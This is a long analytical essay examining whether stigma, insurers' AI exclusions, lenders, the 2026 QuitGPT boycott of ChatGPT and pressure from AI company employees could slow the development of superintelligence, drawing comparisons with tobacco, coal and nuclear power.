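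About a tenth of American adults smoke today, down from more than 40% in the mid-1960s, although the World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that one adult in five worldwide still uses tobacco. Tobacco companies have made up for falling cigarette sales by raising prices and selling nicotine pouches and heated tobacco, as XYZ's *Branża tytoniowa odżyła. Producenci Marlboro i Lucky Strike'ów święcą triumfy* (2026) explains. Addicted customers keep paying when prices rise. Advertising bans may even help established brands, because newcomers can't advertise against them.

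An industry can lose its standing, and much of its access to governments, without losing its profits. Share prices alone are a poor measure of whether shaming the tobacco companies worked, because the prices held up while the companies lost customers and health ministries were instructed to keep them at a distance. The companies still make enough money to develop new products and defend themselves, so those who hoped that disgrace would bankrupt the industry were wrong.

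### What carries over to AI

Tobacco was an unusually easy target because cigarettes harm smokers when used exactly as the maker intended, which meets something like the "normal use" test that Norway applies to weapons. Most uses of a chatbot are harmless, and many customers are glad to have one. Campaigners against superintelligence would therefore have to persuade people who enjoy AI companies' current products to condemn a future one.

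Tobacco also had millions of identifiable victims with medical records, while superintelligence has none so far. Families have sued AI companies over the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, and those cases may do the companies real damage. But a company can respond with better safeguards for vulnerable users and keep working towards superintelligence, so the stigma would probably attach to those incidents rather than to the business.

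The internal documents are the part of the tobacco campaign that AI campaigners would find hardest to copy. They showed that tobacco executives had denied in public what they knew in private, whereas several heads of AI companies have said openly that their technology could cause human extinction. It is simpler to accuse a company of lying than of carrying on despite a danger it had disclosed. Lawsuits might still uncover something comparable, such as safety test results much worse than a company had admitted, but the tobacco documents came out after decades of sales and injuries. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, campaigners can't wait that long. They also lack a tax or a legal settlement to pay for years of advertising.

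AI developers are in one respect more exposed to stigma than tobacco companies. A tobacco company can survive on its existing customers and needs few outsiders to keep making cigarettes. A developer trying to build superintelligence needs scarce researchers, new data centres and, unless it has a rich parent company, billions of dollars from investors. If researchers, suppliers and investors became ashamed to deal with it, the work would slow down even if its existing products stayed profitable.

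## Insurers and lenders, from coal mines to AI companies

An insurer can sometimes stop a company from operating by refusing to cover it, whereas an investor who sells a company's shares takes no cash from it. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny that insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude, so shipowners stopped carrying the crude and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

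Insurers and lenders both have this power over companies that need them and can't easily replace them. Credit can also depend on insurance, since projects that need a lot of capital are unlikely to attract it without cover for costly accidents (Fortune, 2022).

Governments forced insurers to drop the Iranian cargoes, so coal is a better guide for campaigners. Coal campaigners had to persuade insurers and banks to turn away paying customers.

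### How insurers came to refuse coal

Since 2017, Insure Our Future, a coalition of campaign groups, has pressed insurers to give up coal. Insurers already had experience refusing business from particular industries. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) mentions that Allianz restricts cover for controversial weapons, AXA for tobacco and Generali for companies with poor human rights records. In 2018 Allianz stopped selling or renewing stand-alone insurance for mines that produce thermal coal, which power stations burn.

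By 2022, 41 insurers had coal exit policies, up from 35 a year earlier, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022* (2022). These insurers held 62% of the reinsurance market, where insurers buy cover for their own losses, but only 39% of the ordinary insurance market. Coal companies could therefore still seek cover from most of the ordinary market, though some of those insurers may have needed a reinsurer with a coal exit policy.

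Many of the policies also had large gaps. Insure Our Future's *Insurers accelerated the shift away from coal, new study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 insurers it tracked had adopted coal restrictions by the end of 2019, but only three limited cover for existing coal production. The others ruled out only new projects. Zurich promised in 2019 to stop insuring companies that earned more than 30% of their revenue from thermal coal or mined more than 20 million tons a year, but it would first hold talks with each company for two years.

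Campaigners then asked insurers to restrict oil and gas too. Five major insurers did so in 2021, seven in 2022 and only four in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

### What happened to the mines

Insurance contracts are private, so it was hard to tell whether insurers kept their promises about coal. Carradori and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain the insurance certificates of American coal mines, which name every insurer covering each mine. They collected 9,745 insurance policies at 456 mines from 2014 to 2024. After adopting a coal policy, insurers cut the number of mines they covered by 16% and the coal tonnage they covered by 66%, compared with insurers without one.

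To test whether insurers left because the mines had become more dangerous or were already failing, the researchers compared different insurers of the same mine at the same time. Either problem should worry all of a mine's insurers, but an insurer that had just adopted a coal policy became 12.7 percentage points less likely than the others to be covering the mine. (On average, an insurer in the data was covering a given mine 41% of the time.) The drop grew over about a year, as one-year insurance contracts came up for renewal.

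American law requires coal mines to have insurance, so a mine that can't replace a departing insurer may have to close. Other insurers replaced about 64% of the lost relationships. Carradori and colleagues measured the effect on closures by looking at mines that started the period with at least one insurer that later adopted a coal policy. The policies made these mines 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned. Overall, 11% of mines were abandoned.

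The effect was much larger for mines that lost their cover. When a coal policy led an insurer to drop a mine, the probability of abandonment rose by about 6 percentage points, averaged across mines that did and didn't find a replacement. It rose by about 12 points for mines left with fewer insurers after any replacements. The closures were not concentrated among mines with poor safety records or low coal prices, as would be expected if the mines had been failing anyway. The effect was if anything stronger where coal prices were higher.

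This is better evidence than any from past share sales, but it concerns mines rather than the amount of coal people burned. If a power station's supplier closes, it can buy from another mine. The researchers found only noisy signs that the remaining mines produced less.

Insurers seem to have adopted the policies partly to protect their reputations. Those based in countries with stronger climate policies were more likely to adopt coal policies, although the danger of an accident in a Kentucky mine doesn't depend on where its insurer is based. Specialist and unlisted insurers, which have fewer household customers or public shareholders to embarrass them, were less likely to adopt strict policies. Like most of the companies that signed the landmine pledge, the insurers gave up business they could easily do without. Their total premiums did not change after they adopted the policies.

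### Ways around a refusal

Some coal companies changed insurers. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, had not made its coal restrictions mandatory, and its members came to insure more American mines and more coal. Zurich took on more than three quarters of the mines that AIG dropped in late 2019. Insure Our Future does not oppose insurance for injured miners, in which Zurich specializes, but doubts that this explains most of the increase. AIG apparently dropped these mines before it promised to, since Coal Action Network lists AIG's coal policy among those adopted in 2022.

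In 2022 five insurers, including AIG, Lloyd's and Zurich, still covered 41% of US coal production, according to DeSmog's *Despite Climate Promises, Insurance Companies Are Still Covering Coal*. Coal companies could also try Berkshire Hathaway, Starr or Everest Re, which had adopted few or no restrictions.

The Indian conglomerate Adani spent years looking for money to build the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, Australia, while one large bank after another ruled out lending to it. In November 2018 Adani announced that it would pay for the mine itself. It built a much smaller mine than it had first planned and was ready to export the first coal at the end of 2021. The banks' refusals probably helped to shrink and delay the mine, although court challenges and slow approvals also delayed it. A company without a rich parent company would have had more trouble replacing the banks.

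More than 200 financial institutions had policies restricting coal by May 2023, twice as many as in April 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2023). This count includes pension funds and asset managers as well as banks, so it overstates the number of lenders that refused to finance coal. Coal miners had also just earned record profits, and a miner with plenty of cash needs fewer loans. State-owned and local banks can replace foreign ones where the government wants a coal plant, so a London bank's refusal may have little effect there.

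Insurers and banks also formed alliances to cut emissions, which should have made it harder for a coal company refused by one to turn to another. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance lost many of its members in 2023, after Republican attorneys general in the United States suggested that it might break competition law, and closed in 2024. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed in October 2025, after the largest American banks had left. Outside an alliance, a bank or insurer can still keep its own policy on coal, but it has to decide alone whether to refuse a customer that a competitor might accept.

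### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurers began to withdraw from AI in 2025, although no comparable campaign had pushed them to. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard liability policies, which pay when somebody sues a business. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately but wanted the option for the future. Berkley's wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved.

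Most American insurers use standard policy forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), and insurers could use the exclusions from January 2026. The broadest form removes cover for injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. Another applies to a company's products and finished work.

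The forms spread quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a count of regulatory filings up to 31 July 2026 found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 of them already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed, which seems to misread the same count.

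Both numbers can make the trend look larger than it is, because they count filings in each state and one insurer can file several forms in dozens of states. CSIS puts the number of insurers behind such filings at more than 60. The count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, but an approved exclusion affects a customer only if the insurer puts it in the policy. AIG told the *Wall Street Journal* that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as is common in the industry.

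These exclusions mostly protect insurers from claims against businesses that use AI. For example, a builder might ask a chatbot for one cost estimate and do the rest of the job without AI. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the builder's insurer could refuse to pay. The insurer has made no moral judgement about the company that built the chatbot, and may use the same chatbot itself.

Insurers have financial reasons to be nervous about AI. They have little data on past losses and usually can't see how a customer uses AI. Losses from generative AI have already ranged from a few hundred dollars, which Air Canada owed a passenger after its chatbot invented a discount, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Above all, thousands of businesses rely on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of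 $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from a single mistake by an AI provider.

Until insurers add exclusions, a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, which is known as silent cover. Silent cover makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, according to a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, wrote with help from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

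### Whether the exclusions hurt developers

Developers could lose business if their customers can't insure their use of AI. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other developers offer similar terms, though they and OpenAI promise to cover some copyright claims. A hospital or bank that uses the model bears most of the remaining risk, and if its insurer won't share that risk, it may decide to use less AI. CSIS fears that a general withdrawal by insurers could bring AI adoption to a "screeching halt".

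That seems too gloomy so far. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). Many customers may not yet have noticed the exclusions, or may not have them in their policies, so the effect could still come. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if they do so. The American insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. One CSIS sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, also has a stake in the matter because it developed the scheme for licensed AI inspectors that the paper recommends.

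CSIS cites a table that makes the gap in insurance for AI-related losses look wider than it is. The table, from an insurance industry think tank called the Geneva Association, compares 14 kinds of loss with eight kinds of business insurance, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But a business needs only one policy that covers a given loss, and insurance for employment disputes, for example, isn't meant to cover patent claims.

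Even if the exclusions reduced sales, they would mostly discourage people from using today's chatbots and agents. A developer with rich investors could keep trying to build superintelligence while hospitals that use its products disputed coverage with their insurers.

### How much cover a developer can buy

Developers have trouble insuring themselves too. By October 2025 OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than the possible cost of the lawsuits against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* reports that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their online risks since the 2010s.

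A few insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Munich Re's main AI policy pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard, for instance by making more errors than promised. AIUC also offers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla up to $25 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover doesn't exist.

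In the registration statement for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. According to National Law Review, the company also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

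An American coal mine that can't get insurance might have to close, because the law makes it stop work without cover. No similar law applies to Anthropic, so the shortage of insurance exposes its shareholders to more risk but doesn't stop it from training models. In disclosing the shortage, Anthropic was warning investors that they might have to bear the losses.

Insurance is also poorly suited to the harm that campaigners against superintelligence fear most. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to file a claim. Even in much smaller disasters, the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses $50 million whether the accident causes $50 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Its inspectors may get a company to fix a chatbot that issues refunds by mistake, but they have much less reason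 to ask whether the company's next model could escape human control.

### Compulsory insurance and government guarantees

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear power operators must. This would give insurers the power over AI developers that they have over coal mines. A developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to stop, unless the law let it offer its own money as security.

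However, nuclear power also suggests that when a government wants an industry nobody will insure, it takes on some of the risk itself. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the power companies could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the federal government backed the operators' liability. Under the modern version, each operator's own insurance pays first, all operators share the next part of the bill, and the government backs both.

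Some people in the industry now want a similar guarantee for AI. The AIUC report outlines one with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a guarantee but introduce it in stages, once better data on losses are available. It acknowledges that AI is a harder case than nuclear power, because reactors are in known locations, while companies have built the same AI model into thousands of unrelated businesses.

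Whether insurance would slow AI down depends heavily on the terms of any government guarantee. Without one, compulsory cover could stop a developer that insurers considered too dangerous. A generous guarantee could make the same developer look safer to investors while taxpayers carried the worst risks. A guarantee with strict inspections might reduce accidents, but it would also show the public that the government considered the work worth supporting.

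China is using insurance to speed up AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines telling insurers to support AI and other favoured technologies, with special reserves to help pay for losses. The state-controlled insurer PICC sells cover for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. An American developer could cite China's policy when asking its own government for help, much as arms makers cite their rivals.

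### Who pays for the data centres

Data centres and chips are so expensive that even well-funded developers rely on other companies' borrowing. One company, which bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could turn to Broadcom for most of their money, so they have to judge Broadcom's finances at least as carefully as Anthropic's.

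Developers' other contracts vary in how much they would reassure a lender. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can cancel with ninety days' notice. Anthropic also has a twenty-year lease on a data centre campus that TeraWulf is building in Kentucky. A bank could lend much more confidently against twenty years of rent than against a contract that might end in three months, but only if it expected Anthropic to survive for the full twenty years.

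Some financiers have stayed away from particular projects for ordinary financial reasons. In December 2025 the investment firm Blue Owl, which had backed other data centres for the software company Oracle, did not join a $10 billion one in Michigan meant for OpenAI. Press reports linked this to worries about Oracle's debts and the terms of the deal, while Oracle said that the site's developer had chosen another partner. Nobody suggested that Blue Owl had a moral objection to superintelligence.

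A guarantee helps to show whether a bank is refusing a loan for financial or moral reasons. If Broadcom promises to repay the loan, a bank that feared losing its money should become willing to lend, while one that thinks the project is wrong should still refuse, because the guarantee doesn't change what the data centre is for. A bank's refusal to finance AI would therefore be good evidence of stigma if the loan was well guaranteed, but weak evidence if it was risky.

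Banks that refused to lend on moral grounds would also face practical problems. A bank knows what a coal mine will produce, but the same data centre can train a frontier model, run a hospital's records and stream films. The richest hyperscalers, which run cloud data centres at the largest scale, can pay for many buildings out of their profits, as Adani eventually did for its mine. Banks would have most influence over younger companies that need to borrow, and over the firms that build data centres for them.

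### Could fear of loss turn into stigma?

An insurer that expects to lose money on a customer raises the price or refuses, while one that is ashamed of a customer refuses even at a good price. By that test, insurers are not ashamed of AI companies. They are competing to insure AI data centres, which Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". Staff from the insurers QBE and Generali put their names to the AIUC report alongside researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers would presumably have been more reluctant to do so if AI developers carried a stigma that spreads to associates.

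The history of cyber insurance supports the same conclusion. Insurers removed cyberattacks from ordinary policies in the 2000s and 2010s and then sold separate cover for them, which took about twenty years to become a large business. The exclusions did not stigmatize companies for owning computers. AI seems to be following the same path, with new policies already on sale, although they still provide far too little cover for the largest developers.

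Insurance can even improve a developer's standing. Specialist insurers often test a model before they cover it, so a policy lets the company tell nervous regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to insure it. A $50 million policy would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible damage, but it may still reassure people who don't check its limit.

Insurers' fear of loss could still help campaigners, because most people cannot judge whether an AI laboratory's safety tests are any good, but they understand what it means when insurers won't cover something. Campaigners could easily quote Anthropic's own statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. But this would stigmatize AI companies only if people concluded that the companies are wrong to continue, and not just that their work is new and hard to price. Nuclear power operators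 have needed government support for their liability since 1957, and plenty of people still regard their work as respectable.

Individual executives could also come to fear personal liability. Many companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect their leaders from it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to pay if a company had reported a safety problem internally under the voluntary accord that developers signed in September 2026. Executives who might have to pay for a disaster themselves have a strong reason to take warnings seriously, but companies might also report fewer problems to avoid losing coverage.

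Campaigners who wanted insurers to refuse AI developers on principle could approach those that have already given up business for the sake of their reputations. Axis Capital, which Insure Our Future ranked among the best insurers for its coal policy, is a backer of the AI insurer Armilla. Munich Re, which has promised to stop supporting new oil and gas fields, also sells AI cover. Refusing to sell a developer a $50 million liability policy would hardly affect it. Refusing to insure the construction of its data centres would do more, because lenders are reluctant to finance a large building without cover. Insurers would also lose far more money than they did when they dropped a few coal mines.

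## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026 a loose group of activists called QuitGPT asked people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT, the world's most popular chatbot. Any user could take part by deleting the app, whereas few people are in a position to refuse an AI developer a loan or an insurance policy.

### Donations and immigration enforcement

The organizers' first complaint was about political donations. On 12 September 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. According to Everything-PR (2026), the two gifts made up nearly a quarter of what the group raised in the second half of that year. OpenAI says its employees' political giving is personal and that the company has not donated to any such group. QuitGPT also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a recruitment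 tool powered by ChatGPT, as Futurism reports.

QuitGPT explained on its website why it had targeted ChatGPT rather than other chatbots, according to an unofficial copy from 3 February. The group said that OpenAI was losing three times as much as it earned, that ChatGPT's market share was slipping, and that many of its young and progressive users had never heard of alternatives such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The organizers hoped to frighten other chief executives by making an example of one company.

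In February the organizers counted just over 17,000 signed pledges, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. By the middle of the month they were claiming 700,000, and the Pentagon then gave them a much bigger issue to campaign on.

### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

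On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a California court ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk label under the second law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The judges decided that training Claude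 to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Much like stigma, the label gives other companies a reason to avoid Anthropic, but it does so by law. The government was punishing Anthropic for limiting what its technology could do, however, while campaigners against superintelligence want developers to accept more limits. Other developers may have learned that refusing the government is riskier than annoying their customers.

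OpenAI's contract also allowed "all lawful purposes". QuitGPT said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) that this included "killer robots and mass surveillance". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) denies this and lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The weapons clause was narrower than that list suggests, because it applied only where law or department policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas fully autonomous weapons would need them on the weapon itself.

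### Four million of what?

In early March, QuitGPT raised its claimed number of participants from 1.5 million to more than 2.5 million. The larger figure combined people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. It could therefore include people who still used ChatGPT. By June the campaign claimed four million, an estimate based partly on share counts, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

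*Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organizers published by the whistleblower charity Psst.org, shows how such a number can be inflated when repeated. Its introduction says they got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. In the interview itself, the organizers say that four and a half million people have joined through social media and a petition, and estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions would bring in $48 million a year. The organizers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI was not publicly listed, so there was no share price to check this against.

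Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, provides better evidence. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%. The organizers put the rise at almost 600%.

A 295% increase means nearly four times as many uninstalls, but Lee doesn't say how many people deleted the app. If one user in 10,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday. The figures for downloads and daily users are easier to interpret.

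| Change from the day before, United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Despite the two daily falls, ChatGPT's US audience was only 2% smaller than a week earlier. The weekend, when fewer people are at work, may explain part of the daily falls. Lee also reports a 17% fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, but she compares a Sunday with the previous Monday, so the weekend may explain part of that fall too.

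Claude reached first place in the US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. It had ranked 124th in late January and had climbed about a hundred places before the dispute peaked. Its downloads jumped on Friday 27 February, when most of the news was about Anthropic's refusal, so some new users were probably rewarding Anthropic more than punishing OpenAI.

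Claude's daily users in the United States rose by about 27% over those three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio also held in the United States, Claude's gain was equal to less than half a percent of ChatGPT's audience there. A modest loss for OpenAI was enough to make Claude the most downloaded app in the country.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI amended the agreement within three days. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a clause saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording also covered personal data bought from companies, which critics had feared the government could feed into an AI system. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according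 to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared the next day, the two sides had agreed the wording but not formally signed it.

The amendment was a real but limited concession. OpenAI had said from the start that it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, and the amendment stated this more clearly. It did not change the clause on autonomous weapons. Outside readers disagreed about how much surveillance the word "intentionally" and the references to existing law would still allow.

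The boycott was also only one source of pressure on OpenAI. The Decoder mentions both departing users and public criticism from OpenAI's employees, and Altman's announcement reused a message he had written for staff. Press coverage was hostile too. Because all of this happened over one weekend, nobody can tell how much the cancellations added to the pressure.

QuitGPT continued the boycott. It wants OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and it wants OpenAI to refuse work on mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The new clause partly met the surveillance demand but did not address the donations.

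### Whether the users came back

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users around the time of the boycott, and OpenAI cited 1.2 billion users in late September 2026. If both figures count weekly users, the total grew by about a third in seven months. Even if all four and a half million supporters of the boycott had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost about half a percent of the users it had in March.

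Growth on that scale rules out the collapse some organizers hoped for, but it doesn't show that everyone came back. The totals are worldwide, while the Pentagon dispute mattered most to Americans, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. Lee's data end on 3 March, too early to distinguish a lasting loss from a brief one. Estimating lasting loss would require following the same American users for months and separating paying customers from free users. OpenAI loses $20 a month when a subscriber leaves, but a free user's departure reduces computing costs and might even save the loss-making company money at first.

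Large customers matter more than individual subscribers. The organizers describe a campaigner at the University of Edinburgh who collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year, as much revenue as roughly 4,000 individual subscriptions.

### When boycotts get results

Research on earlier boycotts suggests that media attention was more likely than lost sales to change OpenAI's behavior. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by the Northwestern Institute for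 Policy Research, he says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales.

Bad publicity did lower share prices. The Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, reports that they fell by half a percent on average after the announcement of a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if it continued. King (2011) reports in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* that demonstrations and celebrity endorsements attracted coverage but did not affect the initial fall in share price. QuitGPT had both, including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters and support from the actor Mark Ruffalo.

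The ChatGPT boycott fits this research well. It was in the news constantly for several days, OpenAI was already under criticism for the donations, and the company changed the contract before anybody could have known what the cancellations would cost. OpenAI also tried to look good without answering the complaint, saying that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms and that it opposed the label on Anthropic. McDonnell and King, who studied 221 boycotts, describe companies responding similarly, by advertising their good conduct to dilute an accusation without refuting it.

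Earlier studies estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, but the concessions were often small. In 2001, for instance, Toyota withdrew an advertisement that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Giving up superintelligence would be a far larger concession, so the success rate is very weak evidence that customers could make a developer do it. The estimate also excludes boycotts that newspapers did not cover.

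### Leaving one developer for another

QuitGPT never asked OpenAI to stop building more capable AI, and its organizers told Psst.org, "we are not an anti-AI movement". OpenAI could meet all their demands and keep working towards superintelligence at the same speed. The boycott is therefore evidence that users will punish a developer over surveillance, weapons and politics, but it doesn't show whether they would do so over the danger of a future system. Its politics could even put off people who worry about that danger. The superintelligence statement has signatories from both left and right, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and some of them are unlikely to join a boycott meant to punish a company for supporting Trump.

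The campaign also directed people to OpenAI's competitors, including Claude and Gemini as well as a few smaller services such as Lumo and Confer. Claude saw the clearest increase. In The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues that the great boycotts succeeded because switching to another brand of coffee or beer was easy. Switching chatbots is easy because several frontier developers sell nearly the same thing, which is also why switching does little to slow the race.

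Households boycotting General Electric could buy light bulbs from companies outside the nuclear weapons industry, whereas customers who left ChatGPT for a rival moved to another AI developer. Such switching may improve how the companies behave, because Anthropic gained customers by refusing a contract term, and its competitors will have noticed. But it also rewards the developer that looks most responsible, and a good reputation makes it easier to raise money and recruit.

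The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a broader boycott in September 2026. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accuses all the frontier developers of knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent or a serious plan. He opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens. He wants developers to stop building, or at least deploying, systems that nobody can trust, and would end the boycott once the developers "get their house in order".

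Refusing generative AI altogether would keep users from moving from one frontier developer to the next, but it would be much harder than cancelling ChatGPT, because people would have to give up something they find useful without a similar replacement. According to Tom's Guide, many users would find deleting ChatGPT about as realistic as deleting Google Search, and Marcus is asking them to delete its competitors too.

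## Employees of AI companies as a source of pressure

OpenAI can replace a ChatGPT subscriber much more easily than a researcher who can train a frontier model, because very few people know how to do that. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

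A company loses more when a leading researcher leaves than when a small shareholder sells. Someone else buys the shares and the company carries on as before, but replacing the researcher may take months, and a competitor may gain the work the company loses. A believable threat to leave also puts pressure on the employer, because it makes the employer weigh those losses in advance. Insiders' criticism is also more damaging than a shareholder's, since journalists and legislators assume that insiders know what is happening.

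The most dramatic use of this power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to anyone who wanted one. Fortune (2023) credits this threat with reversing the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because the upheaval endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who are hard to replace can evidently force a developer to change course, but they may use that power to keep it growing.

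### Google and Project Maven

In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Within a week it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

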